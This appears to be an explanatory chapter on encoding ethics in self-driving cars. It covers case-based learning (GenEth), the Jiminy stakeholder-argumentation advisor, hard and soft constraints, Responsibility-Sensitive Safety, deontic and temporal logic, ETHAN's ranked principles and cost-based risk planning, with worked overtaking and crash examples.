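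An invented case shows how this would apply to the cyclist. Suppose the features are the cyclist's safety, obedience to the law and the passengers' time, and that the scores for passing minus the scores for following are

(safety, law, time) = (−1, −2, +2)

The ethicists' earlier judgements might have produced the principle that passing is preferable if the safety difference is at least 0 and the law difference is at least −1. Passing fails both conditions, so the car follows. If the ethicists approve of passing in a new case where the differences are (+1, −2, +2), because the car behind frightens the cyclist, the program must adjust the inequalities to include that case. The principle can cover cases the ethicists never discussed, and the software can explain a choice by listing how the options compared on each feature.

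The Andersons first used GenEth with medical ethicists and scenarios prepared by hand. They later connected it to a simulator for Nao, a small humanoid robot, which had to choose between six actions such as recharging itself, reminding a patient to take medicine and notifying an overseer. They also tested its learning method on assisted driving, using written cases rather than a vehicle on the road. In these cases, the software decided whether to take control from a human driver, who in one case was speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

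Obtaining the scores is a weak point. In the systems that Dennis and Fisher reviewed, the researchers either used very simple methods to gather evidence or supplied the information themselves. A car would have to work out from camera images that the cyclist's safety deserves −1. The method also needs experts who agree, but the car behind the cyclist has to act even while they disagree.

### Passengers' own settings

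*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the people in the car choose for themselves, using a dial that runs from full priority for other people, through impartiality, to full priority for the passengers. The passengers would then be responsible for a choice that the manufacturer would otherwise make.

Gogoll and Müller replied in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that letting people choose their own settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose a selfish setting reduces the risk to a car's own passengers by 1 unit and adds 3 units spread over everyone else. Each passenger is safer with the selfish setting, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person gains 1 unit of safety and loses 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choices that are best for each person separately produce a worse result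 for all of them. Pedestrians are in an even weaker position because they have no setting to choose.

The EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles already forbid settings that rank passengers above people outside. This leaves settings that affect mainly the passengers, such as how long they are willing to wait behind a cyclist, and settings that make the car more careful than the law requires. A passenger could reasonably ask the car never to cross a solid line, even where an exception applies. Passengers have a weaker claim to choose a narrower gap when passing a cyclist, because the cyclist bears the risk.

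### How the Jiminy advisor combines stakeholders' norms

A builder who uses more than one of these sources will find that they conflict. The Jiminy advisor, named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, is a design for an ethics module that represents several stakeholders and looks for a recommendation they can all support. The design first appeared in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), and the 2023 version changed how it settles hard cases. Both versions are paper designs, illustrated with a smart home and a smart speaker. The University of Luxembourg's *Publications* page lists two successors, DJ4ME and Dialogue Jiminy. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses Jiminy as the basis for π-NoCCHIO, a design for software that learns by trial and error.

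Stakeholders cannot hold a discussion while the car is moving, so each of them supplies norms in advance. A norm has conditions and a conclusion. In the 2023 version there are three types:

- A *regulative norm* creates a duty: if the line is solid, stay in the lane.
- A *permissive norm* creates an exception: if something obstructs the lane, the car may cross the line.
- A *constitutive norm* is a definition: a fallen branch counts as an obstruction.

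Stakeholders can follow different moral theories, or none, because the module works only with the norms. If the current facts don't trigger any duty or definition, the module makes no recommendation and the vehicle plans as usual.

An argument applies one or more norms to observed facts to reach a conclusion. For example, a branch is lying in the lane, a branch counts as an obstruction, and the car may cross the line to avoid an obstruction, so the car may cross.

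One argument *attacks* another if its conclusion is contrary to the other's conclusion or to one of the steps leading to it. The attack is a *defeat* if the attacking argument is at least as strong as the part it attacks. Observed facts are stronger than definitions, and both are stronger than duties, so the software cannot conclude that a lane is clear because it ought to be. Permissions are also stronger than duties, since otherwise they could not create exceptions. Two contrary duties are equally strong and defeat each other.

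A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it defeats another. The set *defends* one of its members if, whenever an outside argument defeats that member, some argument in the set defeats the outside argument. An *extension* is a set of arguments that the module can accept together. Extensions can be defined in several ways, and Liao and colleagues use *preferred* extensions in their main example. These are conflict-free sets that defend all their members and cannot be enlarged without breaking one of those conditions. If A defeats B and B defeats C, the only preferred extension is {A, C}, because nothing defeats A, and A defends C by defeating B.

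The module begins by working out the extensions of each stakeholder separately. If all the resulting duties are compatible, it recommends them. If they conflict, it goes through three stages:

1. *Combining arguments.* The module puts all the stakeholders' arguments together and lets them attack one another. An argument that its own stakeholder accepts may lose to somebody else's.
2. *Pooling norms.* The module treats all the norms as one collection, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders. This can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone.
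3. *Ranking stakeholders.* The module applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances, and removes or reverses defeats accordingly.

A stage resolves the conflict if the remaining extensions contain no contrary duties. No stage involves counting votes, so two stakeholders with the same view do not automatically outweigh a third.

### An overtaking example

In a hypothetical case, a car has been behind a cyclist for two minutes on a road with a double solid line, and its sensors detect no oncoming traffic. The passenger has supplied the norm that the car should cross the line and pass after two minutes if no traffic is coming. The law requires the car to stay in its lane if the line is solid but permits it to cross if something obstructs the lane, without defining an obstruction.

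The facts yield argument P, that the car should cross, and argument L, that it should stay in its lane. P and L defeat each other, so {P, L} is not conflict-free, and {P} and {L} are both extensions (omitting the observed facts from each set). The outcome then depends on what the manufacturer has supplied.

Suppose the manufacturer's norm is that the car may stay behind any cyclist. This yields an argument M, which is a permission and therefore stronger than the passenger's duty. M defeats P without being defeated in return, which leaves no argument against L. The only preferred extension is {M, L}, so after combining the arguments, the module recommends staying in the lane.

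Suppose instead that the manufacturer has supplied only a definition that counts a bicycle travelling below 20 km/h as an obstruction. Combining the arguments changes nothing, because the definition alone doesn't contradict P or L. If the module pools the norms, it can apply the law's permission to the manufacturer's definition and form a new argument, N, that the bicycle is an obstruction and the car may therefore cross. N defeats L, which was the only argument against P, so the module recommends crossing the double solid line.

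Finally, suppose the manufacturer has supplied nothing relevant. P and L are still tied after the norms are pooled, so the module turns to its ranking rules. One rule might give the law priority over the passenger on roads with a solid line. P can then no longer defeat L, and the car stays in its lane.

| Manufacturer's norm | Stage that settles the conflict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The car may stay behind any cyclist | Combining arguments | Stay in the lane |
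| A bicycle below 20 km/h counts as an obstruction | Pooling norms | Cross the line |
| None | Ranking stakeholders | Stay in the lane |

The passenger's norm and the law were the same throughout. In the second version, the manufacturer's definition triggered a legal exception that lawmakers may have intended for fallen branches. Liao and colleagues recognise that stakeholders may not want their norms combined with a rival's judgements, and suggest accepting the first recommendation that resolves the conflict. That doesn't help here, because no stage before pooling resolves it. Lawmakers could add a definition under which a bicycle is not an obstruction, but the two definitions would then be equally strong, and the ranking rules would have to determine which one prevails.

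Permissions create a more serious weakness because they are stronger than duties no matter who supplies them, and the ranking rules compare only arguments of the same type. A passenger who supplied both a duty to cross and a permission to cross would defeat the law's duty at the first stage, even if the law ranked above the passenger. A builder would therefore have to control who may supply permissions, perhaps by letting passengers supply only duties and preferences.

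Later stages can add conflicts between the stakeholders. In the main example of *The Jiminy Advisor*, a smart speaker overhears evidence of a serious danger to society. Its owner wants it to protect privacy but also to report such dangers, the manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission, and the law requires data protection. Combining the stakeholders' arguments left two extensions. Pooling their norms produced an additional argument and more conflicts, leaving three extensions. Applying the ranking rules then resolved the conflicts in favour of obeying the law and reporting the danger.

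Time is also a problem for a vehicle, because each stage adds arguments or defeats and the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially. Liao and colleagues suggest that the vehicle should use the best recommendation available at a fixed deadline. In the second version of the overtaking case, a deadline before the pooling stage would leave the car with a tie.

Settling every conflict before the car leaves the factory might be simpler, since the stakeholders have to identify the sensitive situations in advance anyway. The short summary version of *The Jiminy Advisor* gives two reasons for running the module instead: stakeholders can change during the life of a system, and the module keeps a clear record of who supported which decision. Both advantages seem compatible with preparing the answers in advance. If the norms depend on 15 facts that are each true or false, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768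 combinations. A manufacturer could compute a recommendation and an explanation for each, store them in the car, and repeat the calculation whenever a stakeholder changes a norm.

### Who sets the ranking

The 2019 version settled hard cases by ranking values. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family's norms favour telling the parents but not the police, while the legal norms favour calling the police. Each norm promotes certain values, and the module compares the values behind each extension. Liao and colleagues assumed that legality ranks first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health.

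This ranking alone did not determine the answer. Under one method of comparison, a set of values wins if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything else, so the home calls the police. Under another method, a set passes if each of its values ranks at least as high as some value in the other set. Both sets pass because both include health, the lowest-ranked value, so the result is a tie. Somebody therefore has to choose the method of comparison as well as the ranking.

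The paper takes the ranking as given and expects certification authorities to supply one when they approve a system for sale. It suggests that users could set the ranking if the system is not critical, but a car clearly is critical. It also leaves open how to treat stakeholders fairly. For example, a user who writes norms after reading everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

The 2023 version has no fixed ranking of values, on the grounds that people may never agree on one. Its rules rank stakeholders according to the circumstances, so the law might take priority when life is in danger and the user when it is not. A stakeholder cannot gain priority merely by insisting on its own disputed view of the situation. Liao and colleagues again assume that somebody has supplied the rules. They state only that the source depends on the field of application, and do not identify who has the authority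 to set the ranking.

Regulators have ranked only the most important principles for self-driving vehicles. Human life comes before property, and passengers do not come before other people. No official text ranks a cyclist's comfort against obeying a solid lane line, or either of them against the passengers' time. Unless a regulator sets these priorities, the manufacturer, which is also a stakeholder, will set them.

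Even when people disagree about how to rank the stakeholders, a builder can test how much the ranking affects the module's recommendations. Three stakeholders can be ranked in six ways, so the builder can run the module on a set of recorded encounters under each ranking. Most of the recommendations may turn out the same. The builder can then take the encounters where they differ to the regulator, along with the norms that conflict in each.

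## Writing principles as rules

A regulator might settle a disputed ranking by deciding that a car may never cross a solid line just to save its passengers time. The planner can't use that decision as an English sentence, so in a rule encoding engineers turn it into a prohibition, an obligation or a limit that every possible action either meets or breaks.

### Duties as hard constraints

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with optimal control, a method that finds the steering, throttle and brake commands with the lowest total cost. Their controller predicts the car's path at N points over a short period. At each point i it computes the error e(i) between the predicted path and the desired one, and it also adds up the changes in the steering angle δ:

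J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The weights C₁ and C₂ determine how far the car may stray from the desired path to keep the steering smooth.

An engineer could add collisions to this total and weight them a million times as heavily as a change of steering angle. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this. When some weights are orders of magnitude larger than others, the calculation can become unstable and produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions. A sum also obscures the fact that no amount of smooth steering makes up for hitting a pedestrian.

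They instead write the duty as a hard constraint, a limit the planner may not break whatever the gain. The controller then minimises J only over trajectories that stay clear of pedestrians, cyclists, cars and other obstacles. If the smoothest path has a J of 2 but clips a cyclist, and the only clear path has a J of 900, the car takes the clear path, however sharply it has to steer.

A double yellow line can also be treated as a boundary that the car's path may not cross. The mathematics is the same as for a physical limit such as the turning radius, so the planner rules out paths that cross the line in the same way it rules out turns too tight for the car to make.

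### Why "avoid collisions" and not "minimise injury"

Gerdes and Thornton start from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. To follow this law, a car would need a concept of harm and a way to predict which actions cause it. But a laser scanner gives the car much less information than a human driver gets from looking at the same street. The software sometimes misclassifies objects, and it may not detect a pedestrian's posture or which way the person is facing. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed injury calculations are very useful when the information about the objects is uncertain.

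To avoid a collision, the car only needs data on where things are and where they are going. This narrower duty also limits what people can expect of the car, which must not start a collision but doesn't have to sacrifice itself in an accident that would otherwise not have involved it.

Gerdes and Thornton propose three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
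3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or 2.

The software only has to sort objects into three categories, which Gerdes and Thornton considered possible with the sensors of 2016. They accept that the results will sometimes be worse overall, as when the car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They think society might tolerate that in exchange for a clear respect for human life. The categories are coarse. A motorcyclist is about as exposed as a cyclist but seems to belong under rule 2 with the trucks, and rule 2 treats a scrape in a car park the same as a head-on crash.

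A possible fourth rule is to obey traffic laws unless they conflict with the first three. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that traffic laws should be strict rules, because people don't treat them that way. Drivers cross double yellow lines to get past double-parked vehicles, and Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Gerdes and Thornton would therefore keep strict rules for collisions and weigh traffic laws against other goals.

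### A blocked lane and an infeasible problem

Gerdes and Thornton compared rules with costs by simulating a car on a straight two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle in the car's lane. The car could stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. When they made both lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there. This obeyed every rule, but it left the passengers stuck and gave the drivers behind a longer obstacle to get around.

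The car went around on the left when the penalty for crossing the left boundary was low, as in a passing zone. The constraint against collisions still prevented it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. Where the oncoming lane was too hazardous, the car could use the shoulder. These results come from simulations, but similar controllers have run on real test vehicles.

In each of these cases the car could avoid a collision. Suppose instead that it is travelling at 50 km/h when a pallet falls off a truck and lands 10 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. A van is coming the other way, and a cyclist is riding on the shoulder.

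| Action | Result | Collision rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Hits the pallet | 3 |
| Swerve left | Hits the van | 2 |
| Swerve right | Hits the cyclist | 1 |

No trajectory satisfies every constraint, so the problem is what mathematicians call *infeasible*. The planner still has to choose an action, because a car at 50 km/h moves another 1.4 metres every tenth of a second and its steering and brakes need commands throughout. If the planner returned only an error message, the car might hit the pallet at full speed, whereas braking hard at once would cut the impact speed by about half. Both outcomes break the same rule, so a pass-or-fail test cannot show that braking is better.

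Gerdes and Thornton deal with this by making the constraints soft, so the car can break them when it has no alternative, but at a high penalty. When the penalty is highest for breaking rule 1 and lowest for breaking rule 3, the car in the example brakes and hits the pallet.

Rules are more likely to conflict as engineers add more of them, and they can conflict even when no one is in danger. A car can obey the rule against crossing the line by stopping behind a fallen branch. But if the branch is just beyond a junction and another rule forbids stopping in the junction, a car already in the junction has no lawful option.

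### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to keep the car out of situations in which it can no longer avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, who worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They began with the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and broke it down into five rules of common sense:

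- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way unless others give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculated the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's response time. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes at b₂ while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b₁. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

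Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives sample values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the gap must be at least

4.2 + 0.1 + 26.2 − 12.1 = 18.4 metres

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. To prove that this prevents a collision, it is enough to show that the cars are apart at the beginning and when the rear car stops, because in the worst case the gap is smallest at one of those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to prove the result for movement along the lane.

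RSS is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed them. Such a car can still be hit, because it cannot stop the cars around it on a motorway from driving into it. Hasuo adds that the rules could help establish who was liable for a collision, because at least one party must have broken them.

These guarantees depend on the parameters. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the safe gap would rise from 18.4 to 30.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming this of every car would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set the values. A lower b₂ keeps traffic moving, but a car will occasionally stop faster than the formula assumes. For a car behind a cyclist, both at 15 km/h, the sample values give a gap of 3.1 metres. If the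 cyclist rides into an opening car door and stops almost at once, the same car could need 4.2 metres.

Hasuo describes several gaps in RSS. Researchers have to write and prove a separate rule for each of a huge number of kinds of situation, such as following, merging or crossing. The formulas also use measured positions and speeds, which may be wrong.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, criticise RSS for considering the car's relationship with each of the other vehicles separately. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it leaves the car with no responsibility for a crash between two other vehicles. A car that keeps braking for no reason could make the driver behind brake too, and a third car might then run into the second. They argue from their formal version of the rules that RSS permits a car to facilitate such accidents. The proof is narrower than the example,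 because their formula covers only a car that makes the accident certain, while repeated braking makes it more likely. The example is still a good objection. Gerdes and Thornton acknowledge a similar problem with their own rules, under which a car that avoids a collision can leave other vehicles unable to avoid one.

### Writing a rule with an exception

Formulas for distance cannot express a rule such as "do not cross a solid line unless something blocks the lane". For that, researchers often use temporal logic, which describes what is true over time. The symbol □ means "now and at every later moment", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". With → for "if … then", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the basic rule is

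□(solid → ¬cross)

The exception goes into the condition:

□((solid ∧ ¬(blocked ∧ clear)) → ¬cross)

A rule can require that the car never cross a solid line unless its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. Signal temporal logic can also express measured quantities and time limits. For example, □(cross → ◇[0, 8 s] back) requires the car to be back in its lane within eight seconds of any moment when it is across the line.

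Temporal logic describes what a car does, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain why this differs from describing what it ought to do. In temporal logic, □p means that p is true at every moment, which implies that p is true now. If □p were read as "p is obligatory", every obligation would therefore be met, and none could be broken. If a car then crossed a line illegally, that fact would contradict its rules. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the rules could not be used to work out what the car should do next.

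Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, avoids this by treating "ought" as a separate operator. In simplified notation, O(A / B) means that the car ought to ensure A if B is true, and P(A / B) means that it may. The line rule becomes:

- O(¬cross / solid)
- P(cross / solid ∧ blocked ∧ clear)
- O(return / cross)

The last formula applies to a car that is already across the line, whether or not it had permission to cross.

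A logic also needs a method for working out which obligations hold. In the version that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use, every possible future has a value. One action beats another if it does at least as well whatever other road users do, and better in at least one case. The car ought to do whatever all the unbeaten actions have in common. Suppose a branch blocks the lane and the values are as follows:

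| Action | Nothing coming | Van coming |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 5 |
| Go around | 5 | −100 |

Waiting is better than going around, so the car ought to wait. Given that nothing is coming, only the middle column counts and the two actions are equally good, so the car may go around but does not have to. The result is a general duty with an exception, as intended.

However, this result is sensitive to the values chosen. If going around is worth 6 when nothing is coming, neither action beats the other, and the general duty to wait disappears despite the −100. The logic also leaves out how likely the van is. An engineer who writes rules this way still has to choose the numbers carefully.

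The wording of a rule can also have unintended consequences. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first wrote the RSS rule on right of way as a duty not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. A car sliding on a wet road cannot stop, so it could fulfil that duty only by making everyone else give way, which is unreasonable. They changed the rule so that a car without the right of way must not proceed, and added a duty for the whole group to let somebody go. They did not formalise the RSS rules on limited visibility and avoidable crashes, which they considered too vague.

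Researchers had expressed motorway rules in temporal logic by 2020 and junction rules by 2022. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys ways to use such rules throughout the driving software. Translating laws by hand is slow, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a procedure for turning legal text into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. *MakSafe* (2026) and *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combine statements about time with statements about space. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a strict order of priority among rules to plan for situations where a car cannot obey them all.

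Most of this work is about traffic law and safety. For ethics, *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking a system against ethical properties throughout its development, with an adjustable order of priority for resolving conflicts. It also describes a deontic temporal logic by Priya and Rao, who tested it on programs that predict reoffending and loan outcomes, not on vehicles.

### How ETHAN ranks plans

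In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) give a reason for ranking principles rather than only adjusting scores. They imagine a hospital robot that can resuscitate a patient now but will then be unable to reach its charger. If further emergencies are likely enough, the robot gets a higher expected score by leaving the patient and recharging. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, partly because nobody would trust a robot that left a dying patient. They propose grouping explicit principles of equal importance into classes and ranking the classes.

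Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed ETHAN, a working example of ranked principles, for uncrewed aircraft (*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*). ETHAN is a belief-desire-intention agent that normally follows plans its programmers have written and checked in advance. If none of those plans applies, or those it has tried have failed, it requests new plans from a separate planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the principles it might break.

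Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, sets out how ETHAN compares two plans:

1. A plan that breaks no principles is better than one that breaks any.
2. If both break principles, ETHAN ignores those that both would break and compares the most serious remaining one on each side. The plan with the less serious violation is better.
3. If those violations are equally serious, the plan that breaks fewer principles is better.

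In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Its principles are to avoid damaging itself (rank 1), hitting airport equipment (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a crewed aircraft (4), where a higher number is more serious. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and hitting the runway lights, which breaks principles 1 and 2. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, which breaks 1 and 3. Continuing straight ahead risks hitting a crewed aircraft, which breaks 4. Both turns risk damaging the aircraft, so the choice between them depends on principles 2 and 3. Hitting equipment is less serious than hitting a person or a crewed aircraft, so ETHAN turns left.

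The program printed in the paper lists these ranks in reverse, with 4 for self-damage and 1 for the crewed aircraft. This is probably a misprint, because Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left, whereas under the paper's own ordering the printed ranks would make ETHAN continue towards the crewed aircraft.

ETHAN checks whether a plan breaks a principle, but not how badly. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an aircraft that must make an emergency landing either in a field with power lines or on an empty road. Both landings would break only the principle against damaging property, so ETHAN ranks them equally, even if one would cause far more damage.

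Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and its principles, from least to most important, are to avoid delay (1), discomfort to the cyclist (2), crossing a solid line (3) and a collision (4). Following the cyclist breaks principles 1 and 2, while passing on an empty road breaks principle 3. The car therefore follows, even for the rest of the journey. If the builder swaps principles 2 and 3, the car passes as soon as its presence causes the cyclist any discomfort. Neither order produces the sensible policy of waiting for a while and then passing, so the builder has to add a time limit to one of the principles.

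Dennis and colleagues tried ETHAN in three aviation scenarios, using planners programmed specifically for them. They also used model checking, which examines every possible case in a simplified model, to confirm that ETHAN followed its ranking.

### Where written rules go wrong

Even an agent that follows its rules perfectly can do something its designers didn't want. Dennis and Fisher programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, which allows an action with bad side effects but forbids using something bad as the means to something good. When a fire broke out in the dark, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people. The designers had assigned a value of −1 to the lights, because lights use electricity, and +10 to people's safety. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so the electricity use counted as a bad means to a good end, and the home did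 not evacuate anyone.

Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved those rules without noticing the problem. The designers could not initially agree on how to fix it. A car with the same principle might not brake hard to avoid a crash, because the passengers' discomfort would be part of the means of avoiding it. Stakeholders therefore need to see the behavior the rules produce in particular situations, as well as approve the list of rules.

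Exceptions make this harder because they can conflict with one another. If the rule against crossing a solid line has ten exceptions, there are 45 pairs to check, plus the cases where three apply at once.

The thresholds that define terms such as "obstruction" cause problems too. If a bicycle counts as an obstruction below 20 km/h, the car's permission to pass will switch on and off as the cyclist's speed varies between 19 and 21 km/h, possibly while the car is in the oncoming lane. The builder could let the car begin to pass only if the bicycle is below 18 km/h, and withdraw permission only if the bicycle exceeds 22 km/h. This prevents rapid switching, but regulators would have to approve two numbers instead of one.

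The reliability of an ethical rule depends on the accuracy of the information it is applied to. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, observe that machine ethics researchers generally assume their systems will have detailed and sometimes subtle information, but seldom say so. In ETHAN, for example, the planner supplied the list of principles each plan would break. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, therefore claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

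If a rule depends on five facts and the perception system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, all five are right only about 95 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Gerdes and Thornton's collision rules are fairly robust to such errors, since a car that mistakes a cyclist for a signpost still tries not to hit it. The mistake matters when the car cannot avoid every collision, because it then gives the cyclist the priority of a signpost.

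Exceptions are more vulnerable to such errors, because a false report can permit something dangerous. A builder can reduce the danger by requiring positive evidence for an exception. Suppose the car needs eight seconds in the oncoming lane to pass the cyclist at 40 km/h, and oncoming traffic may be travelling at 80 km/h. The car and an oncoming vehicle would together cover about 267 metres in that time, so its sensors must confirm that at least that much road is empty. If they reach only 150 metres, detecting no vehicle does not show that the lane is clear, and the rule should treat it as occupied.

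## Writing principles as costs

If a car needs 267 metres of empty road to pass a cyclist, a rule treats 260 metres the same as 20, because both are too short. In a cost encoding, engineers give each trajectory a cost, a number that rises as the empty road gets shorter. The planner can then distinguish a slight shortfall from a large one and weigh either against the passengers' time or the cyclist's discomfort. It adds up each trajectory's costs and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. Some advisory modules use utilities instead and choose the highest total.

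### Cost functions as consequentialism

Gerdes and Thornton compare a planner that minimises costs to an act consequentialist. The planner predicts the result of each available action, scores it and takes the action with the best score, repeating this as the situation changes. A right, a promise or a traffic law affects the choice only if an engineer has given it a cost.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, writes a simple version as

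f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a trajectory, x is one of its possible outcomes, s(x) is the severity of that outcome and P(x | X) is its probability. In Goodall's example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. Trying to squeeze past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but causes a worse crash than the head-on collision if it doesn't.

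Suppose the severities are 80 for leaving the bridge, 50 for the head-on collision and 90 for a failed attempt to squeeze past. If the bus has a 10 per cent chance of correcting its course, squeezing past has an expected severity of 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the car should hit the bus. Once the chance exceeds about 44 per cent, squeezing past has an expected severity below 50 and becomes the best choice.

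Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because assigning severities means putting death, injury and property damage on one scale. Insurance costs in dollars would provide such a scale, but a car that used them to choose which of two vehicles to hit would hit the cheaper one.

The total also depends on whose harm it includes. Gerdes and Thornton observe that a car that counts mainly harm to its own passengers has little reason to avoid pedestrians, because hitting a pedestrian usually injures the passengers less than hitting another car. Counting everyone's harm equally can leave passengers seriously injured. *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car that has stopped for a pedestrian when a distracted driver approaches from behind. If the car moves aside, the driver may hit the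 pedestrian. A utilitarian car would stay and absorb the impact, even if the crash left its passenger quadriplegic, because the pedestrian's death would be worse. Goodall expects most people to reject this, since the passenger did nothing to cause the danger. Engineers could add a cost for harming people who are not at fault, but they would have to decide how large to make it.

### The helmeted motorcyclist

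In Goodall's example of two motorcyclists, a car that minimises expected injury hits the rider with a helmet, whose chance of serious injury might be 0.3, rather than the rider without one, whose chance might be 0.5. Gerdes and Thornton extend the example to safer cars, which would also become preferred targets. If drivers and riders learned of this, some might stop paying for protection, which would leave them worse off in every other kind of crash. The cost function leaves out this effect because it covers only the immediate crash.

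Reversing the preference does not help much. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that hitting the rider without a helmet would seem to punish people for breaking the law.

A builder could instead leave helmets out of the calculation and use 0.4 for both riders. Something unrelated, such as their positions, would then determine which rider the car hits. If it hit each kind of rider equally often, the average chance of serious injury would be 0.4 instead of 0.3. The added risk is probably worth accepting because collisions with no good option are rare and helmets protect riders in all the others.

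Sex raises the same problem as age under the German and EU bans. Goodall cites an analysis of fatal crashes in which a woman was 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age in the other car, so a car using accurate harm estimates would tend to steer towards the man.

### How the Geisslinger algorithm estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, apply costs to ordinary driving as well as to crashes, aiming to share risk fairly. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist to illustrate this problem. Moving towards the cyclist puts the cyclist at more risk, and moving towards the truck puts the car's passengers at more risk.

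The algorithm, which appeared in a journal in 2023, has four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts them into four validity levels: valid, too risky, leading to a collision, and physically impossible.
3. It takes the highest level that contains any trajectories and calculates their costs.
4. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the planner begins again at the next time step.

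A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. The planner combines this prediction with the shapes of the car and the other road user to estimate the probability of a collision. The estimate accounts only for uncertainty about road users' movements, so a cyclist whom the perception system has missed does not add to the estimated risk.

The planner then estimates the harm a collision would do. For road user A in a collision with B, it first calculates the sudden change in speed:

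Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist at 15 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Their speeds differ by 35 km/h. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h.

A second formula converts the change in speed into a harm value H between 0 and 1:

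H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The value is the probability of at least one serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. With invented values of c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0, the cyclist's harm is about 0.15. If the collision has a 1 per cent probability, the risk to the cyclist is 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015.

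The harm model has no inputs for age, sex or helmets, and it excludes property damage. Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. As a result, the model classes both a broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury as serious, which is itself a controversial judgement.

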